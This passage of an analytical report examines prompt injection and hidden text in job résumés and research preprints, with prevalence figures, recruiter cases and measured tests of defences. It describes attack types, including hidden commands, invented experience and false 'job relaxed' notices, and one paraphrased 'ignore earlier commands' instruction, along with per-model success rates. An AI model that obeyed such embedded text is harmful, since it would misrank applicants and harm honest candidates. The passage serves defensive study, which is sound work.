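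Indeed has published a separate estimate for commands alone. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, report that at least 0.01% of résumés, or 100 in every million, contain a command. That is a tenth to a quarter of the hireEZ rates. Indeed may attract different applicants, and its figure is a minimum because it counts only the commands a monitoring system caught.

A command can also be hard to tell from ordinary enthusiasm. One of the shortest passages in Indeed's data is only a request to the reader to hire the candidate, and GPT-5-mini (2025) did not flag it. Augey and colleagues accept that such a phrase could be a sincere plea.

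The real commands that Akdemir and Levy published from Indeed came from the summary and skills fields, so at least some commands survive when software sorts a résumé into fields. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that applicants prefer keywords because commands probably drop out during sorting. A simpler explanation is that hidden keywords are an older and better-known trick.

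#### Why general detectors miss hidden keywords

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but only 0.9% of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, so they can miss a hidden list of programming tools, which looks the same as a visible one in extracted text. If about ten of the 100 résumés contained commands, as the wider dataset suggests, PromptArmor may have found most of them. Augey and colleagues tested four smaller, ready-made detectors on 168 real résumés with injected commands, and three of them found 6% or fewer.

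### Whether the practice is spreading

Hidden text in résumés is older than language-model screening. *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (Schneier on Security, 2023) described applicants who copied keywords or a whole job advertisement into their résumés in white type to fool programs that used simple pattern matching. Fortune (2024) called the practice a years-old trick that had resurfaced.

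Much of what the study counts as prompt injection would probably exist without language models. In the ATS data, the cascade flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. In 2019 the hidden text was mainly data injection, which applicants presumably aimed at keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within the earlier range.

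Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. They did not test either explanation. Commands may have become more common even as the overall rate fell, since they make up a larger share of the more recent Applicant Match dataset. But the two datasets come from different sources, which alone may explain the difference.

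According to Kingery's press release, "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". But in the Applicant Match dataset, which covers the same 17 months, the share of flagged résumés fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%. Both statements can be true if "numbers" means the total number of résumés with hidden text. Zhang and colleagues estimated that total by multiplying each month's rate by the number of résumés the product received, and found that it kept rising.

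If the rate fell by a third and the total still rose sevenfold, the product must have received about ten times as many résumés by the end. A company that wins new customers could see such growth even if applicants behave as before. The total matters to hireEZ, which has to process all these files, but it is a poor measure of whether applicants are becoming more likely to hide text. The data suggest that they became less likely to do so after 2024. The study's abstract also blurs the difference between the total and the rate by stating that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years.

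### Surveys and company estimates

A much higher figure, 41% of American job seekers, is widely quoted for the use of hidden text. It comes from *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Greenhouse surveyed 1,200 job seekers in the United States, and 41% admitted to using prompt injections, which the release describes as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of the rest, 52% said they were considering it.

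The release gives the sample size but not how Greenhouse found the respondents or worded the question. With 1,200 people, chance would move the result by only about 3 percentage points either way, so the wording and the choice of respondents matter far more. In the same survey, 36% said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview. That figure could include people who only blurred their background, and the question about hidden text may have been just as broad.

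The claim became broader as others repeated it. Fortune (2025) attributed the 41% to US job seekers, as Greenhouse had. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, published later on a careers site, omits the country from its headline and implies that people are hiding text now, when the figure counts anyone who had ever done so. The article itself warns that Greenhouse sells software to detect this behaviour and that the figure looks high next to detection rates.

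One of those lower rates comes from Greenhouse, which estimates that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article also reports that ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the share among all the company's résumés was probably a "single digit percentage".

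| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, survey | 41% | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text |
| ManpowerGroup | About 10% | Résumés scanned with AI that contain hidden text |
| Greenhouse, own résumés | 1% | Résumés that contain a trick |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1% | Résumés with hidden text that appears manipulative |
| Augey and colleagues | At least 0.01% | Résumés with injected commands |

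ManpowerGroup's figure may be high because it covers hidden text of any kind. In the hireEZ study, about half of the résumés that broke a visual rule were harmless, so harmless text would explain a gap of about twofold, but not tenfold. ManpowerGroup may also receive different applicants, or run its AI scans on résumés that are more likely to contain hidden text.

The 41% is a share of people, whereas the detection rates are shares of résumés. Someone who hid text once and then sent 50 ordinary applications counts as a user of hidden text in the survey, but only one of their 51 résumés contains any. This difference can't easily explain the whole gap. If all job seekers sent the same number of applications, a rate of 1% would mean that the 41% hid text in only about one application in 40. People who believe the trick works probably use it more often than that.

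Missed cases don't explain the gap either. Even the highest miss rate compatible with the manual review would raise the hireEZ figure to only about 4%. Hidden text outside the résumé, such as on a personal website, could add more, but probably not ten times as much. Most likely, many respondents took the question to include ordinary keyword tailoring, or answered carelessly.

The survey's other result on hidden text fits the lower estimates better. Of the hiring managers Greenhouse surveyed, 22% had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who noticed every case would have a 22% chance of finding at least one in 25 résumés. Managers usually see many more résumés than that but miss most hidden text, so the 22% figure is compatible with a rate near 1% and doesn't support one near 41%.

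### Applicants whom recruiters caught

Paul Lee, the chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. According to People Matters, which relayed a report by Business Insider, the text contained instructions for AI systems to ignore their earlier commands and classify the applicant as highly qualified, regardless of the person's real credentials. The case worried Lee partly because the job required integrity.

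The New York Times article describes several more cases. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, noticed a hidden command in an engineering application only because he had turned all the text black. He called the applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, who had copied the idea from TikTok and did not get the job. Another candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photograph. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects those candidates.

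These cases confirm that applicants hide commands, but they can't show how often the commands work. Recruiters who find hidden text usually discount it or reject the candidate, and successful attempts go unnoticed.

### Applicants who credit hidden text for interviews

The New York Times also interviewed applicants who believe the trick worked. One recent graduate sent her normal résumé to about 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden praise that ChatGPT had helped her write and applied for about 30 more jobs. She got six interviews and accepted an offer from a medical business.

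If hidden text made no difference and every application had the same chance, at least six of her seven interviews would fall among those 30 applications only about once in 200 times. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if she had been chosen in advance. But thousands of applicants have tried hidden text, so luck alone would produce many similar results, and the applicants who see a sudden improvement are the most likely to post about it or talk to a reporter.

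Other things may have changed as well. She sent the second batch later, perhaps to employers who were hiring more urgently or for jobs that suited her better. She also could not know how many of these employers used a language model to screen applications. A fair test would add the hidden text to randomly chosen applications and keep everything else the same.

Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, hid praise in his résumé and uploaded it to Indeed. He received five interview invitations within days. The article about him doesn't report how many he would normally have received, so there is nothing to compare the five with. At least one recruiter rejected him after finding the hidden text.

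According to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, a Reddit user who had gone three months without a reply claimed to have received three interviews after adding hidden text to a résumé. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) recounts what appears to be the same story, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the hidden text caused the interviews. One of the commands in the Reddit post appears word for word among Zhang and colleagues' examples from real résumés. Applicants evidently copy popular wording, so a few viral anecdotes can spread a trick whether or not it works.

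Recruiters tend to be just as confident that hidden text fails. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that he couldn't think of one legitimate tracking system it would work on. Leaming called the odds of success "incredibly slim", though he thought they had been reasonable two years earlier. Neither man offered test results, and ManpowerGroup has an interest in discouraging applicants from trying it. In controlled tests, success depends heavily on the model. Wanjura and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tried resisted simple commands.

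### Hidden prompts in research preprints

In July 2025, reporters searched English-language preprints, research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, for hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reports that they found such instructions in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv, most of them in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. The instructions, in white or very small type, were to give a favourable review or not to mention weaknesses.

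According to The Decoder, a KAIST professor called hiding prompts in papers unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. Springer Nature allows some use of AI in peer review, but Elsevier prohibits it. Under a ban like Elsevier's, a hidden prompt can influence only reviewers who break the rules.

The best defence of hidden prompts is that they are traps for reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot, but this defence is weak when the prompt asks for a favourable review. A favourable review looks normal, so it does little to expose the reviewer, and it benefits the author if nobody notices. A trap only has to make the review recognisable, for example by making the chatbot include an unusual phrase.

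Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports, citing the journal Nature, that it was unclear how often AI reviewers acted on these instructions. In later experiments, hidden instructions in conference papers had large effects on some models and almost none on others, but those results don't show what happened to these 17 papers.

Seventeen papers are too few to estimate a rate, and the reporters could find only instructions worded in ways they thought to search for. They could search preprints because those are public, but grant proposals and bids for contracts are usually confidential, so a funder or buyer would have to search its own files. Chen told Kingery that any system in which AI scores, filters or decides could face similar attacks, such as those for visa applications and electronic exams, but he gave no actual cases from those fields.

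### Cheating or an answer in kind

Many applicants who hide text see it as a fair response to automated screening. Razak argues that if agencies may screen CVs with AI, he may use a trick aimed at AI. Oliver sees nothing wrong with it, because no human reads the application at that stage and a candidate just needs a first chance. Sarah Franklin, who runs the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that many candidates see recruitment as a black box, which gives them a reason to experiment.

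Applicants with the right skills can reasonably fear that software will overlook them. In Greenhouse's survey, only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified applicants, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritised. The Interview Guys cite a report by OWASP, a software-security organisation, that some employers hide instructions in job advertisements to catch applications written by AI, and employers who do this can't easily object to hidden text in itself.

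Park objects because she wants candidates who present themselves honestly. Daniel Chait, the chief executive of Greenhouse, told Dodds that prompt injection is an attempt to subvert the fairness of the process. The harm to other applicants strengthens this objection. Anyone whom a hidden command pushes off a shortlist faced the same opaque software without using a trick. Applicants who use hidden commands to retaliate against an employer for choosing that software harm their rivals instead.

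Applicants don't need to hide text written for the screening software, since white type conceals it only from the recruiter, who might recognise an irrelevant list or a command. An applicant could reply that recruiters dislike long lists of keywords even when the software rewards them, so no single visible version would satisfy both. This is a fair defence of a hidden list of real skills, but not of invented experience or a command telling the model to ignore the applicant's credentials.

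The argument from opacity also assumes that software is what keeps good candidates out. The New York Times article cites the World Economic Forum as saying that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. Dodds cites the forum for a broader claim about automated systems, which could include simple keyword rules. Peditto believes that arbitrary rejection by AI is mostly a myth and that the real problem is the number of applicants. If 500 people apply and 50 are good, most of the 50 won't get an interview however well the software works. Hidden text could then change which of them get interviews, but not how many.

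Taylor told the New York Times that some managers admire the trick as original thinking and others call it deceitful. Leaming does not consider any of it malicious. Managers who automatically reject every flagged candidate will also reject people who did nothing wrong. In the hireEZ study, about one in seven of the cascade's flags was a false alarm, and some of the correctly flagged candidates may have downloaded a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

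## Tests of defences for allocators that read applications

A defence can fail by letting a manipulated application through or by harming an honest applicant, such as a candidate whose résumé template contained hidden text she didn't know about. A good test measures both kinds of failure. Researchers have tested defences against hidden text and injected commands much more than defences against visible persuasion.

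### Removing hidden text

The simplest defence gives the model only the words a person would see. ResumeShield, which Barach released in September 2026, discards everything in a file that a browser would not display and cleans up invisible or disguised characters. It then deletes phrases that look like commands and puts the remaining text in a marked block, which the employer's instructions describe as data. Separate detectors flag suspicious files for a person to check.

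Barach tested it on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained a command to the screening software. He placed the commands in nine ways, eight of which hid or disguised the text and one of which left it in plain view. Half used well-known wording, and the other half were paraphrases he wrote to get past his own filter, as an attacker who had studied it might. The paraphrases don't simulate an attacker who also learns from failed attempts.

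An attack counted as a success only if it changed the screening outcome. If s(c) is the score of the clean résumé and s(d) is the score with the command added, the attack succeeded when the screener obeyed the command, when

s(d) > s(c) + 10

on a 100-point scale, or when the verdict rose to the most favourable category. A command that reached the screener and changed nothing did not count. This is a sensible measure for an employer, but the 10-point margin is wide. Elena's plea added only 3 points and still won her the grant.

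| Stages in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting command-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing text that a browser would not display | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked block alone | 0% |
| All three filters and the marked block | 0% |

Removing undisplayed text stopped two thirds of the attacks. The third that still succeeded matches the share of commands that stayed on the page, in ordinary or disguised characters. Adding the other two filters left 12 successful attacks, the same as the number of paraphrased commands among the commands that stayed on the page.

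The detectors flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés. The four they missed contained paraphrased commands in plain view. They caught every hidden command regardless of its wording, because hidden text in a résumé is suspicious in itself. An applicant can therefore evade these detectors only by leaving the command where a recruiter can read it, which looks bad. Barach calls this a concealment dilemma. It doesn't apply to praise, because praise looks normal in a résumé.

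Removing hidden text also works against data injection, because it doesn't depend on what the hidden words mean. An applicant can still include the same invented experience in visible text, but then a recruiter can ask about it.

A false alarm does little harm to an honest applicant if the software only removes the hidden words, but more if the employer rejects everyone it flags. ResumeShield raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but a tool that wrongly flags 9% of clean résumés would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. On real résumés, about one in seven flags from the hireEZ cascade was wrong. Barach recommends sending flagged files to a person, partly because odd formatting can depend on the tools and templates an applicant has. ResumeShield doesn't yet read PDF or Word files, the usual formats for résumés.

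### Separating instructions from applications

Barach tested the marked block with a program instead of a language model as the screener. The program obeys any command outside the block and ignores any command inside it, so the block was certain to appear to solve the problem completely. He acknowledges that a real model would respect the block only partly, but maintains that the defences should still rank in the same order, with separation ahead of filtering.

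The ranking of the defences depends on the same assumption. Suppose a real model obeys a share q of the commands inside the block. The block alone then leaves a share q of the attacks, which is better than the filters alone only if q is below 16.7%. With the real models in the municipal-aid experiment, roughly two thirds of the successful attacks still worked when delimiters enclosed the applicant's text. Combining the two defences is more promising, because if the model obeys commands that get past the filters at the same rate q, only 0.167q of the attacks remain, or 5% when q is 30%.

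### The résumé benchmark of December 2025

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences on language models. They paired LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements from 14 fields and asked each model to rate the candidate as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the model rated the altered profile higher than it had rated the original.

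They added four kinds of text, each in four positions in the profile:

- Commands told the model that the candidate was a strong match.
- Hidden keywords listed skills taken from the job advertisement.
- Hidden experience described invented jobs that suited the advertisement.
- Job manipulation claimed that the employer had relaxed the requirements, and told the model to accept everyone.

The keywords and invented experience are mainly data injection. Job manipulation combines instruction injection with false information about the job.

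The prompt-based defence was a single sentence telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and then with this warning, for six of the twelve model settings:

| Model | Commands | Hidden experience | Hidden keywords | Job manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 12.6 → 1.1 | 40.0 → 1.3 | 6.6 → 0.3 | 97.5 → 44.2 |
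| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 39.0 → 24.9 | 28.9 → 13.7 | 13.5 → 7.7 | 33.0 → 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 8.1 → 4.2 | 19.2 → 6.1 | 8.3 → 6.7 | 50.8 → 20.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning (2025) | 20.6 → 11.7 | 16.6 → 1.5 | 9.1 → 7.6 | 38.1 → 32.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning (2025) | 92.3 → 22.5 | 97.1 → 22.5 | 93.7 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 56.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 82.6 → 8.4 | 99.6 → 85.9 | 82.4 → 16.5 | 99.5 → 74.9 |

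Job manipulation was usually the most effective attack. GPT-4o mini resisted most plain commands but almost always accepted a false notice that the job had become easier to get. Reasoning reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini from about 95% to 21%.

The very high success rates for the two minimal-reasoning settings call for some caution. A rating can rise only if it wasn't already at the top, so a 97% success rate means that at most 3% of candidates started as strong matches. These models may have rated nearly everyone low before the attack, which would have left more room for ratings to rise. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the increases.

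#### A model trained to notice foreign instructions

Mu and colleagues also trained a model with a method they call FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation). They took 10,000 general examples, each an instruction with some text to apply it to, and inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in the text. The model learned to point out the inserted instruction instead of obeying it. Because the inserted instructions were harmless, the model had to learn to spot text that was out of place rather than text that sounded malicious. None of the training examples were résumés. The method adjusts a small set of added weights, so training takes less computation.

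The next table compares the defences on one model. The paper doesn't name the model, but it is probably Qwen3 8B (2025) with reasoning turned off, which accepted exactly the same share of honest candidates as the model in the table. The figures fit a sample of 463 job-candidate pairs, although the paper reports 150.

| Result | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands succeed | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
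| Hidden experience succeeds | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Hidden keywords succeed | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Job manipulation succeeds | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Average of the four | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

On average, the warning reduced attack success on this small model by 10.1 percentage points, FIDS by 15.4 and the combination by 26.3. With GPT-4o mini, the same warning reduced the average from 39% to 12%, but Mu and colleagues do not report how many honest candidates the model rejected because of it.

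False rejections rose by 12.5 points with the warning, 10.4 with FIDS and 19.4 with both. These are shares of all candidates, so they understate the effect on those who would otherwise have been accepted. The undefended model accepted 46.2% of honest candidates. It rejected about 27% of these with the warning, 23% with FIDS and 42% with both. Some of the improvement in resisting attacks may come from the model becoming stricter, since a screener that rejected everybody would resist every attack. However, a "false rejection" here means that the defended model rejected a candidate the undefended model had accepted, and the earlier decision may have been wrong.

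Training protected better than a warning on average, as Mu and colleagues conclude, but the warning did better against hidden keywords and invented experience. This makes sense because FIDS trains the model to spot instructions, and a list of skills contains none. More than nine in ten hidden passages in the hireEZ résumés were data injections, so an employer who chose FIDS for its better average result could be choosing the weaker defence against the kind of hidden text applicants use most.

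FIDS also needs access to the model's weights, which an organisation that rents a model usually doesn't have. In the training example printed in the paper, the model reports the odd instruction and asks the user what to do, without finishing the task. An employer with 500 applications would need someone to answer those questions.

### Defences for models that write consensus statements

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested a combination of detection, structured opinions and trained reasoning on models that summarise public debates. The data came from a 2023 experiment in which small groups of people in Britain wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A model read each group's opinions and wrote a consensus statement, which was supposed to follow the majority. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion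 with manipulative text and recorded how often the statement changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

The model's task in this experiment resembles an allocator's, although it awards no grants. It reads free text from people who want different results and must apply the same rule to all of them. If it gives one participant extra weight, the others lose influence. Its task is easier than an allocator's in one respect, because every opinion counts equally and it never has to judge who deserves more.

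Across seven fairly small models, orders to the model and claims that no agreement was possible were more effective than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. Groups with balanced opinions were the most vulnerable. Text in favour of a proposal turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing statements into agreement. An allocator could have the same weakness when two applicants are nearly equal.

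Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B (2024):

| Defences in use | Statements that changed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and trained reasoning | 20.2% |

The detector, an OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-Safeguard, identified 99.3% of the manipulative texts and flagged no genuine opinions. The system replaced each flagged text with a note that it had deleted an opinion. Although almost none of the manipulative text reached the model, 47.7% of the statements still changed. Most of these failures must therefore have another cause, most likely that the model was bad at counting opinions. According to the thesis, this is a general weakness of untrained models.

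The system structured each opinion as a position (for, against or unclear) and a short list of reasons written by another model. This removes most of the original wording and some of the nuance. The other model can also invent reasons, and some attacks may survive the summary.

The largest improvement came from training the model to list each participant's position, work out the majority, and then write the statement. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the same purpose left 29.6% of statements changed. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from applying the majority rule correctly, and less from resisting manipulation. An allocator can go further than a consensus writer because its output doesn't have to be prose. For example, a charity that has a score for each applicant can let ordinary software pick the highest.

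The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The detector's near-perfect score was measured on attacks that weren't adapted to evade it. Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a detector is public, attackers can study it and write text to get past it.

### Limiting the effect of visible wording

Elena's plea is in plain view and contains no command, so a defence against hidden text or injected instructions would not remove it. Most of the measures that could reduce its effect are proposals. Of the measures below, only structured extraction was part of a language model test described so far, the one on consensus statements.

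#### Extracting set fields

David C passes on the rule that a model processing an outsider's text should have no more power than that outsider has. Elena can't award herself the grant, so a model that has read her letter shouldn't be able to award it to her either. The model could instead fill in a form with her income, her rent arrears and the date of any eviction hearing, and a fixed formula could then score the form.

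The allocator is content-invariant if two wordings of the same facts always produce the same form. In practice, the model will sometimes fill in the form differently. Let ε be the most that a change of wording can alter the probability of any set of completed forms. Wording then can't change an applicant's chance of winning by more than ε, because the formula uses only the forms. ε is similar to Della Penna's leakage. The charity can roughly estimate ε by rewriting old applications in several styles and counting how often an entry changes, though this doesn't measure the effect of styles it hasn't tried.

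The form has to ask for facts, because a field for "strength of motivation" would let the applicant's plea influence the decision again. The model can also copy a false figure into a factual field, as the municipal assistants did with applicants' incomes.

The form leaves out anything its designers didn't anticipate. A woman who looks after her neighbour's children may have an excellent case for help but nowhere on the form to explain it. A research proposal would lose even more information. A funder could keep an open question at the end for a person to read, which would preserve this information but expose that person to the same persuasion.

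#### Checking claims

Checks against documents or references are the only measure here that deals with false claims in visible text. They take staff time, so an employer might check only candidates who are about to get an offer, and move to the next person on the list if one fails. They also disadvantage honest people without paperwork, such as a tenant whose landlord never gave her a written agreement.

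#### Giving less weight to free text

Frankel and Kartik's theory supports giving less weight to data that people can manipulate. If the charity scores the letter separately, wording can raise the total by no more than its largest possible effect on the letter's score, multiplied by the letter's weight.

The charity chooses how much weight to give the letter, but it needs tests to measure the effect of wording. A low weight most hurts applicants whose strengths appear mainly in the letter, such as someone changing careers whose past jobs look irrelevant.

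#### Extra review near the cut-off

An organisation can also use a limit on the effect of wording to choose which decisions to check. If wording can add at most 3 points to a total, an applicant on 75 would still have at least 72 without it, and should still rank ahead of a rival on 70. Only applicants within 3 points of the cut-off could be on the wrong side because of their wording. The charity could have a second person review those applications using the verified facts but not the letters.

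Checking borderline cases works against persuasive text with a small, known effect. But a command that the model obeys can raise a weak candidate so far above the cut-off that this check would miss them.

#### Lotteries among near-equals

Drawing lots among applicants with similar scores removes the benefit of a few extra points, as Li and Qiu's theory suggests, but every draw risks giving the grant to someone with less need. If the charity draws lots between Dev and Elena, whose verified needs are 70 and 68, the winner's need averages 69, which is 1 point lower than if it chose Dev. Without the lottery, the charity loses 2 points whenever Elena's plea wins her the grant. By this measure, the lottery is worthwhile only if the plea would work more than half the time.

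The calculation leaves out the effort applicants save when they have less reason to polish their letters, and how they feel about the result. Dev may find it hard to accept losing a draw to someone the charity scored lower.

### Whether human review is enough

Mintz calls meaningful human review the single most important safeguard, but cites no test of it. Mu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Three people with experience of hiring in software and machine learning judged 61 pairs of jobs and candidates, and all three found the candidate unsuitable in 19 of them. The models almost always rejected these candidates too, but manipulation led the models to rate 42.2% of them as potential or strong matches. A competent recruiter who read those profiles would probably overrule the model.

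The three people disagreed about most of the other candidates. They reached the same verdict on only 25 of the 61 pairs. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.167. A reviewer can therefore catch a clearly unqualified candidate, but in a close case she adds another opinion, which may be no more accurate than the model's.

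How well human review works also depends on which applications people read. Suppose 200 people apply and the model shortlists 20, two of whom got in through hidden commands. If the model otherwise kept its order, the two people they displaced are ranked 21st and 22nd. If a recruiter discovers the commands and interviews only the other 18, the displaced applicants still miss out. Reading 20 of the 180 rejected applications at random would turn up at least one of them only about 21% of the time, whereas moving the next two candidates up would restore both.

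This remedy requires the recruiter to know which candidates to remove. Software can show her hidden text, but nothing flags a candidate whose application persuaded the model with praise, and the same praise may persuade her too. She also needs to read the original application, because the model's summary may repeat a false figure from it.

Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against hidden text and plainly unqualified candidates, provided that someone replaces rejected candidates with those just below the shortlist cut-off. It is weak against visible persuasion in close decisions. Having people read every application in full would avoid the model's mistakes but leave the organisation little reason to use a model.

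### Official positions and legal duties

In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove and that organisations have to manage through design. He writes that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

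At a security conference in June 2026, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the design of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, OWASP's updated list of risks for language-model applications still ranked prompt injection as the most dangerous (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

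The main official advice is to use ordinary software to restrict what a model can do. That suits an assistant that might otherwise send emails or make payments. It helps an allocator less, because the harm comes from a wrong ranking, and the organisation wants the model to rank applications. David C also recommends keeping logs, since attackers usually need several attempts. A job applicant may make each attempt on a different employer, so a software company that serves many employers can notice the pattern more easily than any one of them.

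Courts have begun to punish people who hide commands in documents. Mintz describes a case in Brazil in which two lawyers used white text in a petition to tell the court's AI systems not to challenge it. The court found the text and fined them.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of such software will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. The security duty covers, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a hidden command in a résumé. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using the system and assign trained people with the authority to override it. Under the Act, those people should also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

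These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the new date for hiring systems is 2 December 2027. The high-risk list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but not systems that award research grants or supply contracts. The Act does not require that equally qualified candidates get the same result regardless of how they describe themselves.
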